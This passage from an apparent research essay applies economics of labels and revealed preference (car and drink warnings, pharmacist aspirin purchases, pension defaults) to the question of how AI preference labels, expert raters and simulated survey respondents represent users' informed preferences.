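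The distortion that remains after the label is $d = \gamma + \tau$, and the harm it does grows with its square. Someone with a distortion of \$2 buys by mistake whenever the product is worth up to \$2 less than its price. That range is twice as wide as with a distortion of \$1, and the average loss per mistake is also twice as large, so the total harm is about four times as great if true values are spread evenly around the price.

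The average squared distortion has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d).$$

The first part is the square of the average distortion. The second, the distortion variance, measures how much distortion differs from person to person. The identity follows from writing each person's distortion as the average plus a deviation, squaring the sum, and averaging over people. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero.

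Suppose half of the shoppers have a bias of 2 and half have no bias. The three labels below all have an average effect of −1:

| What the label does | Distortion, biased half | Distortion, unbiased half | Average | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moves everyone by −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves only the biased half, by −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
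| Moves only the unbiased half, by −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All three labels remove the average bias completely, but one halves the mean squared error, one eliminates it, and one doubles it. The three would look identical in a study that measured only the average effect.

The harmful pattern in the last row is quite plausible. Allcott and colleagues imagine a market for sugary drinks in which "inattentives" drink too much and ignore warnings, while "health nuts" already drink the right amount and overreact to the warnings. A label can also be useful even if its average effect is zero. In another of their examples, two thirds of consumers overvalue a product and the label removes half of their bias, while one third undervalue it by the same amount and the label removes all of theirs. Average willingness to pay does not change, but the mean squared error falls by five sixths.

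Expanding the variance shows what makes the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\gamma + \tau) = \mathrm{Var}(\gamma) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma, \tau) + \mathrm{Var}(\tau).$$

A well-targeted label lowers willingness to pay most among the people who overestimate the product most, which makes the covariance negative. The last term is positive whenever people react differently to the label, so the distortion variance falls only if the covariance is below $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(\tau)$. Even a label that is right on average at every level of bias can therefore do harm if people interpret it in different ways. If its effect is $-\gamma$ plus random noise, the noise replaces the original bias. In the example above, noise with a variance greater than 2 would leave people worse off than no label.

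Allcott and colleagues show in their online appendix that mean squared error is the right measure of welfare in a market only if the market is perfectly competitive, buyers bear the full amount of any tax through prices, no tax is already in place, and people do not mind seeing the label. If the government already taxes the product at the best rate, the tax has corrected the average distortion, and the label can help only by reducing the variance.

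### The car and drink experiments

Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to estimate these quantities. In both, participants stated how much more they would pay for one product than for another by making a series of choices at different prices. They then did this again, with a label on the screen unless they were in the control group.

The final sample in the car experiment was 1,267 people from a panel designed to represent the United States population. They imagined leasing either a Ford Fusion, which gets 23 miles per gallon, or one of three similar cars that get 30. Participants had already reported how far they drove, what they paid for fuel, and how much they would pay for each car if fuel were free. From these answers, the researchers calculated what the difference between the cars should be worth to each person.

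For example, someone who would pay \$200 a year more for the Fusion if fuel were free, but would spend \$300 more on fuel, should be willing to pay \$100 less for it. If they are actually willing to pay \$35 more, their bias is \$135. The choices were hypothetical, but participants earned more money when their choices fitted the values they had stated earlier. Four groups then saw labels showing official mileage figures, the average annual fuel cost, a fuel cost based on the participant's own driving, or an environmental certificate called SmartWay.

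The drink experiment recruited 2,619 people through Facebook advertisements. They chose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives, for example between Coca-Cola and a cola-flavoured sparkling water, and 22% received a pack they had chosen. The labels were an enlarged nutrition table, a stop-sign warning and a graphic warning with a picture.

The bias in drink choices was harder to measure. Allcott and colleagues estimated it from a 28-question nutrition test and from whether people agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They defined an unbiased consumer as someone who knows as much about nutrition as dieticians do and does not agree at all that they drink too much. They used estimates from earlier research to convert people's shortfall from this standard into dollars. This method requires strong assumptions and could count some taste as bias.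 For example, someone might do badly on the test but want just as much cola after learning the answers.

| Pooled results | Cars (\$ per year) | Drinks (\$ per 12-pack) |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 135 | 2.56 |
| Average harm to others | 50 | 1.22 |
| Bias plus harm, as a share of a typical price | 3% | 95% |
| Average label effect | −59 | −0.43 |
| Standard deviation of label effects | 174 | 0.86 |
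| Covariance of bias and label effect (standard error) | −7,744 (21,348) | 0.13 (0.05) |

The figures of 3% for cars and 95% for drinks include harm to others, which is climate damage for cars and the cost to the health system for drinks. This harm matters for public policy but is not part of the buyer's bias, so the figures overstate how badly people judged their own interests. Bias alone came to about 2% of the price for cars and 64% for drinks.

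Every label reduced average demand for the more harmful product, but the effects varied widely between people. The standard deviation of the effects was three times the average effect for cars and twice the average for drinks. Some of this could have been random variation, because people do not give the same answer twice. Allcott and colleagues used the control group to measure that variation and attributed only the additional spread in the labelled groups to the labels.

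The drink labels were poorly targeted. They had less effect on people with more bias, reducing willingness to pay by about 8 cents less for each extra dollar of bias. The estimates suggest they worked better on people who knew little about nutrition but significantly worse on people with poor self-control. The graphic warning's effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too many sugary drinks was just over a third as large as its effect on everyone else. Showing people the consequences may therefore correct a false belief but do little for people who already know the consequences and struggle to act on them.

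How much this matters can be worked out from the two parts of the mean squared error. The published estimates imply the following changes when one counts only the participants' own bias:

| Change due to the labels | Cars | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared average bias | −12,400 | −2.0 |
| Distortion variance | +14,900 | +1.0 |
| Mean squared error | +2,500 | −1.0 |

The drink labels brought people closer to their own interests overall, but the increase in variance cancelled about half of the gain from correcting the average. For cars, the increase in variance slightly outweighed the gain. The direction of the net effect for cars is very uncertain, since the standard error of the covariance is almost three times the estimate.

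The full welfare calculation, which includes harm to others and the response of prices, gives similar results. Without a tax, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the labels reduced welfare by \$0.07 per car per year and increased it by \$0.11 per pack of drinks. If every participant had reacted to the same degree, the labels would have increased welfare by \$4.36 for cars and \$0.18 for drinks. With the best possible tax already in place, the labels reduced welfare by \$4.43 for cars and \$0.07 for drinks.

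The graphic warning reduced willingness to pay for drinks by \$0.51 on average and the nutrition table by \$0.45, so judging the labels by their average effects would favour the warning. But the warning's effects varied more and were less well targeted, and its estimated welfare gain without a tax was slightly smaller (\$0.10 against \$0.12), although that difference is too small to be reliable. The labels differed more clearly in how much participants liked them. On average, participants said they would pay about \$2 to have the nutrition table on their drinks and about \$1 to avoid the graphic warning.

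Allcott and colleagues think it unlikely that their exact estimates hold outside the experiments. Participants chose between only two options, with prominent labels and none of the distractions of a shop, and may have felt that the researchers wanted them to respond. The car analysis also leaves out 822 of the 2,089 people who qualified, because they gave extreme answers. Including them made the estimates much less precise, though not significantly different. The researchers do expect their general finding that variation in a label's effects can matter as much as its average effect to hold. They see no reason to think their simplified setting exaggerated the variation relative to the average, and a real shop might increase it.

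### From product labels to preference labels

In an informed preference label, the simulated outcome plays the same role as the sticker on the car. A rater's first judgement reflects their informed preference plus some bias, and seeing the outcome changes the judgement by $\tau$. The equation for mean squared error applies whatever causes the change, so a developer who shows only that hindsight corrects the average judgement has not shown how it affects the distortion variance. The numbers from the experiments do not apply here, since shoppers' reactions to a soda warning are poor evidence of how raters react to a simulated purchase. The terms for prices and taxes do not apply either.

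The experimental design does carry over. Each rater would judge the same responses twice, with some seeing the outcomes in between and others seeing nothing new. The second group would show how much judgements change by chance. Researchers would also need to estimate each rater's informed preference to tell whether the most mistaken raters received the largest corrections.

A wider spread of ratings does not by itself show that hindsight increased the distortion variance. In Liang and colleagues' human study, ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate labels varied more once participants knew the outcomes. This may be because some had bought a suitable product and others had not, in which case their ratings should have diverged.

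Unlike purchases, preference labels are often checked by counting how many agree with people's preferences, which can hide how serious the errors are. If informed preferences vary evenly in strength, the number of wrong labels depends on the average size of the distortion, but the harm depends on the average squared distortion. In the example with biases of 2 and 0, moving everyone by −1 halves the mean squared error but leaves the average size of the distortion at 1. The agreement rate would not improve, even though the remaining mistakes would be less serious.

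Whether distortion variance harms users also depends on how a developer uses the labels. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when a reward model pools judgements from many raters, but errors that a whole group shares do not cancel within that group. If the half with a bias of 2 are all beginners and the unbiased half are all experts, subtracting 1 from every label removes the error in the overall average but leaves the beginners' average 1 too high and the experts' 1 too low.

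This gives a rough rule for when to rely on pooled labels. Let $u$ be a user's informed preference and $d$ the distortion in their own judgement. If a developer applies the average judgement of a large, representative panel to every user, the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) + \big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big)^2,$$

whereas if each user relies on their own judgement, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) + \big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big)^2.$$

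The average distortion contributes equally to both, so the pooled label is better when people differ more in their errors than in their tastes. They probably do when a false claim is about a feature every customer needs, since some customers are more easily misled than others. The same is probably not true of patients choosing between surgery and radiation once they understand the survival figures, because much of their disagreement is then about how much they value their voices. To apply the rule, a developer has to know how much of the disagreement comes from taste and how much from bias, and can't learn this from a person's ratings alone.

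## Using the choices of informed people to stand for the uninformed

One way to separate taste from bias is to compare people's choices with those of better-informed people. If a pharmacist and a lawyer have similar incomes and shop at the same store, and the lawyer pays three times as much for the same aspirin, the lawyer is probably making a mistake. Economists have developed this kind of comparison in detail, and AI developers reason similarly when they ask experts to rate responses on behalf of ordinary users.

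### The argument and where it can fail

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people choose according to their interests.
2. Informed and uninformed people with the same observed traits, such as age and income, have the same interests on average.
3. Therefore, the choices of informed people reveal the average interests of uninformed people with the same traits.

Let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ chooses option 1 and 0 if they choose option 2, and let $y_i^*$ be 1 if option 1 is their informed preference and 0 otherwise. Let $K_i$ be 1 for informed people and 0 for the rest, and let $X_i$ stand for the observed traits. The first premise is that $y_i = y_i^*$ whenever $K_i = 1$. Adding the second premise gives

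$$\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid K=0, X] = \mathbb{E}[y^* \mid K=1, X] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid K=1, X].$$

The last term is the share of informed people with traits $X$ who choose option 1, which a researcher can measure. If 80% of informed 40-year-olds choose a 4K television, then 80% of uninformed 40-year-olds would want one if they knew the facts. The argument does not identify which uninformed 40-year-olds are in the other 20%.

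The first premise makes an assumption about informed people that economists have traditionally made about everyone. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, break it into three parts: people are the best judges of their own well-being, each person has one coherent and stable set of preferences, and those preferences determine what they choose. Critics reply that people often judge badly and that their choices change with details that should not matter. Some argue that people have no ready-made preferences and construct them when asked.

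Studying only informed people removes mistakes caused by ignorance, but not those with other causes. For example, someone may know what sugary drinks do to them and still struggle to cut down. If a researcher used that person's purchases to infer what is in anyone's interests, the inference would reflect a failure of self-control.

The second premise fails if people's reasons for becoming informed are related to what they want, a problem called selection into being informed. Suppose that 30% of shoppers care enough about picture quality to want an 8K television and 70% do not. If 60% of those who care become informed, but only 10% of the others do, then 25% of shoppers are informed, and 72% of them want 8K. Only 16% of uninformed shoppers would want it if they were informed. Even though every informed shopper chose correctly, a developer who applied their labels to everyone would recommend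 8K sets to a population in which 70% of people are better off without one.

### Pharmacists and headache remedies

Headache remedies are an unusually favourable case for both premises. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) reports that 100 Bayer aspirin tablets cost \$6.29 on the website of the American pharmacy chain CVS, while 100 CVS aspirin tablets with the same active ingredient, dose and directions cost \$1.99.

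The purchase records run from 2004 to 2011 and come from a large panel of American households, whose members scan the barcodes of what they buy. The same households answered survey questions about their occupations and their knowledge. For each of five well-known headache remedies, respondents picked the active ingredient from a list of six. The average respondent answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% for registered nurses, 89% for pharmacists and 90% for physicians and surgeons.

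National brands such as Bayer made up 26% of the headache pills that households bought, but only 8.5% of those bought by households whose main shopper was a pharmacist. The gap remained when Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases in the same area, chain and quarter and controlled for income and other demographic traits. In that comparison, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than people outside health care, and other health workers were 8 points more likely. Shoppers who knew all the active ingredients were 19 points more likely to buy the store brand than those who knew none.

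The difference between knowledgeable and less knowledgeable shoppers is not very convincing alone, because people who are keen to save money may both buy store brands and read the ingredients. Occupation is better evidence, since few people become pharmacists because they like cheap aspirin. Even so, the comparison needs the second premise, and Bronnenberg and colleagues state their version of it openly: the true value of a brand is the same for informed and uninformed consumers. They defend it in several ways:

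- *Matched products.* They compared national and store brands only if the two had the same active ingredient, form and strength, so a preference for gelcaps over tablets cannot explain the gap. Health workers' choices between such features were also similar to other people's, which makes it more likely that their tastes are similar in ways the data do not record.
- *Income and status.* Richer households buy fewer store brands, so the controls for income matter. Physicians also bought more store brands than lawyers, who are highly educated and well paid but have no special knowledge of medicines.
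- *Free samples and staff discounts.* The gap was still 14 points among shoppers who were not currently in paid work.
- *The direction of any remaining difference.* If national brands really were better, physicians would probably care more than other people about getting good medicine and buy more of them. The comparison would then understate how often other shoppers make mistakes.

Among people who knew every ingredient and were sure that store brands were just as safe, the gap in store-brand share between pharmacists or physicians and people outside health care fell to 3 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. That fits the idea that occupation matters because of what people know. But 87% of the pills this group bought were already store brands, which left less room for a gap.

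Pharmacists and physicians were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, which suggests that they are not simply thriftier. Chefs, however, were 11 points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge may carry over from food to medicine. Alternatively, chefs may care less about brands in general, in which case part of their preference for store-brand sugar reflects taste rather than knowledge.

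One acknowledged limit of the study concerns placebo effects. Someone who believes that Bayer works better may get more relief from it. If the extra relief is worth \$5 to them, they gain \$0.70 by paying \$4.30 more, and telling them the facts would make them worse off. The pharmacist's choice would then be wrong for them, though right for the pharmacist. The households in the panel are also more sensitive to prices than Americans in general, so information might affect other people's purchases differently.

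Even if both premises hold, the study does not show whether a given household is making a mistake. If full information would reduce the national brands' share from 26% to 8.5%, and would not lead anyone to switch from a store brand to a national one, then about a third of current national-brand purchases are right for the buyer and two thirds are mistakes, but the data do not show which. This matters little for headache pills, because a label that always favoured the store brand would be right more than 90% of the time.

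Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that chefs were more likely than similar shoppers to buy the store brand in 148 of 241 food and drink categories, and less likely in the other 93. On average, being a chef reduced the chance of buying the national brand by only 2%. Even chefs were willing to pay extra for national brands in most of these categories, so a label that always favoured the cheaper product would be wrong for many informed buyers.

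### People whose choices do not depend on the framing

Many decisions have no expert group equivalent to pharmacists. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (working paper 2018, journal version 2020), Goldin and Reck propose using people's behaviour to find a group whose choices can be trusted. They define a frame as a feature of how a choice is presented, such as which option is the default, that can change what people choose but not what they prefer. They call people consistent if they would make the same choice under every frame.

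Their main example is an internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. In this hypothetical case, 40% of customers consent if the policy is opt-in, meaning that they have to give permission. If the policy is opt-out, so that the company may use the data unless they object, 65% consent. Each customer sees only one of the two policies. If the default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, there are three kinds of customer:

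| Customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always consents | Consents | Consents | 40% |
| Always refuses | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Follows the default | Refuses | Consents | 25% |

The 40% who consent under opt-in have gone against the default, so they would also consent under opt-out. The 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. Together they are the 75% of customers who choose consistently, and 53% of them (40/75) prefer to consent. We can't infer the preferences of the other 25% from their choices. The share of all customers who prefer to consent is therefore between 40%, if none of that 25% do, and 65%, if all of them do.

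The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- *Preferences do not depend on the frame.* This would fail if, for example, the default changed how much customers valued their privacy.
- *The frame a person sees is unrelated to their preferences.* Assigning the policies at random guarantees this.
- *Consistent people prefer what they choose.* Customers who would consent under both policies really do want to share their data.
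- *The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.* Nobody consents only when consent is not the default.

The assumption that consistent people prefer what they choose replaces the premise that informed people choose according to their interests, and it is probably the weakest of the four. A customer who wrongly believes that the company deletes all data after a day might consent under either policy. Their consistency shows that the default did not sway them, but not that they knew the facts. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method removes only the effect of the frame, so any bias that affects choices under both frames remains.

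Dropping the assumption about direction makes the results much less informative. Up to 35% of customers could then be contrarians who always go against the default. If 35% were, only 5% of customers would consistently consent and none would consistently refuse, so the share of all customers who prefer to consent could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

### Who chooses consistently about pensions

Goldin and Reck applied the method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% among those hired under the old opt-in rule and 85.9% among those hired under the new one. By the same reasoning as in the privacy example, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of the consistent employees preferred to enrol.

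To extend that figure to everyone, one has to know whether consistency is related to preference. Let $C$ be 1 for consistent people and 0 for the rest. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y^*] = \mathbb{E}[y^* \mid C=1] - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y^*, C)}{\mathbb{E}[C]}.$$

If the covariance is zero, the consistent employees can stand for the whole workforce. If people who prefer to enrol are also more likely to be consistent, the covariance is positive and 77.7% is too high. Goldin and Reck estimated consistency and preference for enrolment in groups of employees with the same pay, age, sex and race, and found that the more consistent groups also had a stronger preference for enrolment. Compared with employees earning less than \$20,000, those earning over \$50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent, and the consistent employees among them were 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment.

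The estimate for the whole workforce therefore depends on what one assumes about the employees who followed the default:

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
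| They followed the default because they had too little to gain from making an active choice | 56% | 69% |

The last three rows suggest that most employees preferred to enrol, so a label in favour of enrolment would probably be valid at the population level. It might be wrong for particular groups. Goldin and Reck estimate that most employees under 30 who earned less than \$20,000 preferred not to enrol, whatever their sex or race.

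One explanation is that many of these employees expected to leave soon. The firm added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary, but employees could keep this money only if they stayed for two years. Groups in which fewer people stayed that long had a weaker preference for enrolment, and a straight line accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. Goldin and Reck conclude that employees who were likely to leave within two years disproportionately preferred not to enrol. For them, staying out of the plan may have been a sensible choice.

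Goldin and Reck also consider the less favourable explanation that young and low-paid employees may be more inclined to put current spending ahead of their own long-term interests. If so, part of their apparent preference against enrolment is bias that affected their choices under both defaults. Goldin and Reck find the link with leaving reassuring, but it is a link between groups, and Robinson's census figures show that such links can be misleading about individuals. A 25-year-old on a low salary who plans to stay for ten years belongs to a group that mostly prefers not to enrol, but might still be better off enrolling.

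### Two ways to correct for selection

The third row of the pension table comes from matching on observed traits. The researcher groups people who have the same traits and estimates what share of the consistent people in each group prefer an option. The researcher then assumes that the same share of the group's inconsistent people prefer it, and averages the results across groups, weighting each group by its size. Goldin and Reck note that the pharmacist study relies on a similar assumption.

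Matching removes selection only if the recorded traits account for it. Suppose that employees who are good with numbers are more likely both to ignore the default and to want a pension. Among employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, the consistent ones would then be keener to enrol than the others, and matching would still overstate how many people want to enrol. For AI users, the recorded traits might be only age, sex and country, which are weak predictors of whether someone wants blunt or gentle advice.

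The other method uses what Goldin and Reck call a decision quality instrument. This is something that changes how easily people are swayed by the frame but does not change what they prefer, such as time pressure or having to memorise a ten-digit number while choosing. In a hypothetical extension of the privacy example, customers choose under either poor or good conditions:

| | Poor conditions | Good conditions |
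|---|---|---|
| Consent under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Consent under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent customers | 75% | 95% |
| Share of consistent customers who prefer to consent | 53% | 47% |

Better conditions make another 20% of customers consistent. The share of customers who consistently consent rises by only 5 points, so a quarter of these newly consistent customers prefer to consent. This conclusion also requires assuming that better conditions never make anyone less consistent.

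The majority preference among consistent customers also changes, from consenting under poor conditions to refusing under good ones. Under good conditions, at most 50% of all customers can prefer to consent. In this example, a company that trusted only the customers who were hardest to sway would misjudge what the majority prefers.

Preference labels can have a similar problem. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, some majority verdicts changed. The new verdicts may be better, but they represent everyone only if consistent and inconsistent raters have the same informed preferences on average. The equivalent assumption probably didn't hold for the employees in the pension data. Developers could test whether it holds for raters by randomly varying the order of the two responses and how long raters have to read them. If raters who become consistent only when they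 have more time prefer different responses from those who were consistent all along, dropping the inconsistent raters skews the labels.

Both corrections estimate averages. With matching, everyone in a group receives the same estimate, so if 75% of the group prefer to enrol, each member has an estimated 75% chance of preferring it. With a decision quality instrument, the researcher infers that 20% of customers became consistent from a 20-point difference between two totals, but can't identify those customers. The method reveals individual preferences only for people who go against the default, who prefer what they chose if the assumptions hold. Of the 60 customers in every 100 who refuse under opt-in, 35 would always refuse and 25 are following the default, but nothing in their behaviour distinguishes the two groups.

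### Expert raters of AI responses

Pharmacists buy aspirin for their own households, but experts who rate AI responses are judging what is good for someone else. The first premise must then become "informed raters judge according to the user's interests", which requires raters to know what the user wants as well as what is true. Health professionals can misjudge what patients want, as the laryngectomy survey showed.

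Experts notice things that other raters miss. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 9,000 responses from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Both personas comforted people more than the default did. Compared with the default, the friend also agreed more often with the user's account of what had caused the problem or who was to blame, while the therapist agreed less often and offered other ways of seeing the situation.

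When two clinically trained raters both found such endorsement, a majority of lay raters detected it only 60% of the time. Lay raters also judged the personas about equally helpful and desirable. Chi and colleagues argue that such ratings can miss behaviour that might worsen a conflict or someone's distress.

This is good evidence that training helps people recognise endorsement, but it doesn't show whether users are better off without it, because the study measured what the responses contained and not how they affected the people who received them. Some users who have just been treated badly might want a friend to take their side, even if they understand the risks, while others might be grateful for a different perspective. So the clinical raters' labels could be completely accurate about the response and still not show which version a given user would prefer.

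The argument is also harder to apply when experts disagree. Pharmacists' households chose the same type of headache pill more than 90% of the time, which gives a fairly clear answer about what informed people want. But the three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) agreed little when they used the same instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They rated each response on eight factors, and their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the minimum.

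The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their disagreement was also systematic, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist described putting safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces an arithmetic compromise. If two psychiatrists give a response 5 and 4 because it keeps a distressed person talking, and the third gives it 1 because it does not direct them to emergency help, the average is 3.3, which represents none of their judgements.

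Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, and they had only short pieces of text to base their ratings on. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same response may help one user and harm another because of characteristics that a rater cannot see. Each psychiatrist could therefore be right about a different kind of patient. If so, their disagreement is useful for working out which users a response suits, but only with more information about those users. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average rating more precise, but it would not show which approach suits which patient.

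In a more promising design, experts would identify facts that lay raters miss, such as whether a response endorses a one-sided account of an argument, and people who resemble the intended users would then choose between the responses knowing those facts. This would reduce the risk that experts replace users' tastes with their own. It would still rely on the second premise, because people who have been through a crisis and volunteer to rate responses about it may want different things from those who don't volunteer.

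## Whether simulated raters can represent particular people

Developers could try to simulate the people who don't volunteer as raters. If a language model could answer as a particular person, a developer could show it the consequences of two responses and collect an informed label on that person's behalf. Liang and colleagues' simulated rater agreed with the majority of a panel in ten shopping scenarios, but its instructions described a requirement, not a particular person. Much of the evidence on whether a model can answer as a particular person comes from research on simulated survey respondents.

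### How a model answers as a given person

The usual method needs no extra training. A researcher puts a description of the person, called a persona, in the prompt and tells the model to answer as that person would. The persona may be a few demographic facts, a paragraph the person wrote about themselves, their answers to other survey questions, or the transcript of an interview. Researchers often call a simulation built from detailed records of one person a digital twin. They test it with questions that the real person has also answered, after removing those answers from the persona.

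Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The first version of the study reported that simulations reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

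The simulations' accuracy does not show that they captured most of what makes each person different, because a prediction can be accurate without using any information about the person. If 90% of people agree with a statement, predicting "agree" for everyone is right 90% of the time. In the current version of the study, which uses 150 questions from the survey, predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer was therefore about 75% as accurate as participants' own repeated answers.

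Scores that give credit for near misses are even more generous. Many studies measure the distance between the predicted and real answers as a share of the scale's range, then subtract it from 1. Suppose half of a group answer 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answer 6. Predicting 4 for everyone is never right, but each prediction is off by only 2 points out of a possible 6, so it scores 0.67.

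### Separating the person from the question

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (August 2026) removes this advantage by scoring how well a model predicts the difference between a person's answer and the average answer to the same question, or item. The researchers split each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose people give a long, detailed response 60 out of 100 on average, and Dana gives it 85. Five of her extra 25 points might come from a habit of giving everything high marks, which is her person signal. Another 12 might come from her liking for detail, which is her person-by-item signal and would appear again if she rated the response next month. The remaining 8 might be noise.

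Since the person signal mostly cancels out in a preference label, the person-by-item signal is what a simulated rater most needs to predict.

The researchers measured these parts in Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered the same 49 questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8% of the variance in people's deviations from the item means, the person signal for 6.4% and noise for 38.8%. So these deviations are mostly stable and depend much more on the question than on a general tendency to answer high or low.

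The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, which is the test-retest ceiling, the most that any predictor could explain. To see why, write a person's deviation as $d = s + \varepsilon$, where $s$ is stable and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and let $f$ be a prediction that is unrelated to the noise. Then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(d, f)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, f)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)} \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = 0.612.$$

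The prediction reaches the limit only if it follows $s$ exactly. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the same ratio equals the correlation between people's first and second deviations, so researchers can measure the ratio by calculating that correlation.

### How much of the person the models recover

The researchers applied this test to simulations from four sources. In the table below, the "item mean" baseline predicts the average of other participants' answers to the question, using no information about the person. The last column is the squared correlation between real and predicted deviations. The accuracy measures, out of 100, differ slightly between datasets, so they are comparable only within a row.

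| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of item mean | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (new studies on varied topics) | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (2016 American election survey) | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

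The item mean was more accurate in all four datasets. This comparison slightly disadvantages the models because the baseline uses real answers to the same question, which don't exist for a question nobody has answered. The last column is more informative. In Twin-2K-500, the model explained 5.3% of the variance, out of a possible 61.2%. It recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while the same people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The earlier answers fell short of 100% because they also contain noise.

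The models' predictions contained some information about individuals. When the researchers reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to a different participant, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing in all 10,000 reshuffles.

Richer personas helped, but not enough to change the conclusion. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of a person's earlier answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

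Part of the problem is that the language models made poor use of the records. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0% of the variance in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but its results show that the records held more information than the models extracted. It also fell far below the ceiling, though. A record of someone's personality and finances may not help much in predicting their reaction to an unrelated question. In Twin-2K-500, the person-by-item signal the model recovered was 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions about other things.

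Fine-tuning, or further training on people's answers, made the simulated population look more realistic but the simulated individuals less so. In the Megastudy, the spread of predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the person-by-item signal recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.7 to 0.5 points. A developer who checked only whether simulated raters disagreed about as much as real ones would have counted the Megastudy result as an improvement, even though the simulated disagreements matched those of the actual people less well.

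Few studies test whether simulated answers match those of particular people. The researchers reviewed 52 empirical papers that applied simulated answers and found that 35 tested only averages. Six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, but none of those six used the average answer to each question as a baseline for the model.

### Twins in new studies

The Megastudy data come from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science Advances*. The researchers invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as sharing misinformation, online privacy and algorithmic hiring, and put the same questions to each person's digital twin. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. Because most of the material was new, the models were less likely to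 have seen the results in training.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation with no information about the person is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

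Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts made almost no difference to accuracy, but it did improve the correlation. This can happen because twins' predictions can put people in the right order and still be wrong about each of them. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might predict 3 for both, while full personas might predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by 1 point for each person, but only the full personas put the two people in the right order.

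A correlation of 0.197 is still weak. If answers and predictions both follow bell curves, a simulation with this correlation correctly places a person above or below the average about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

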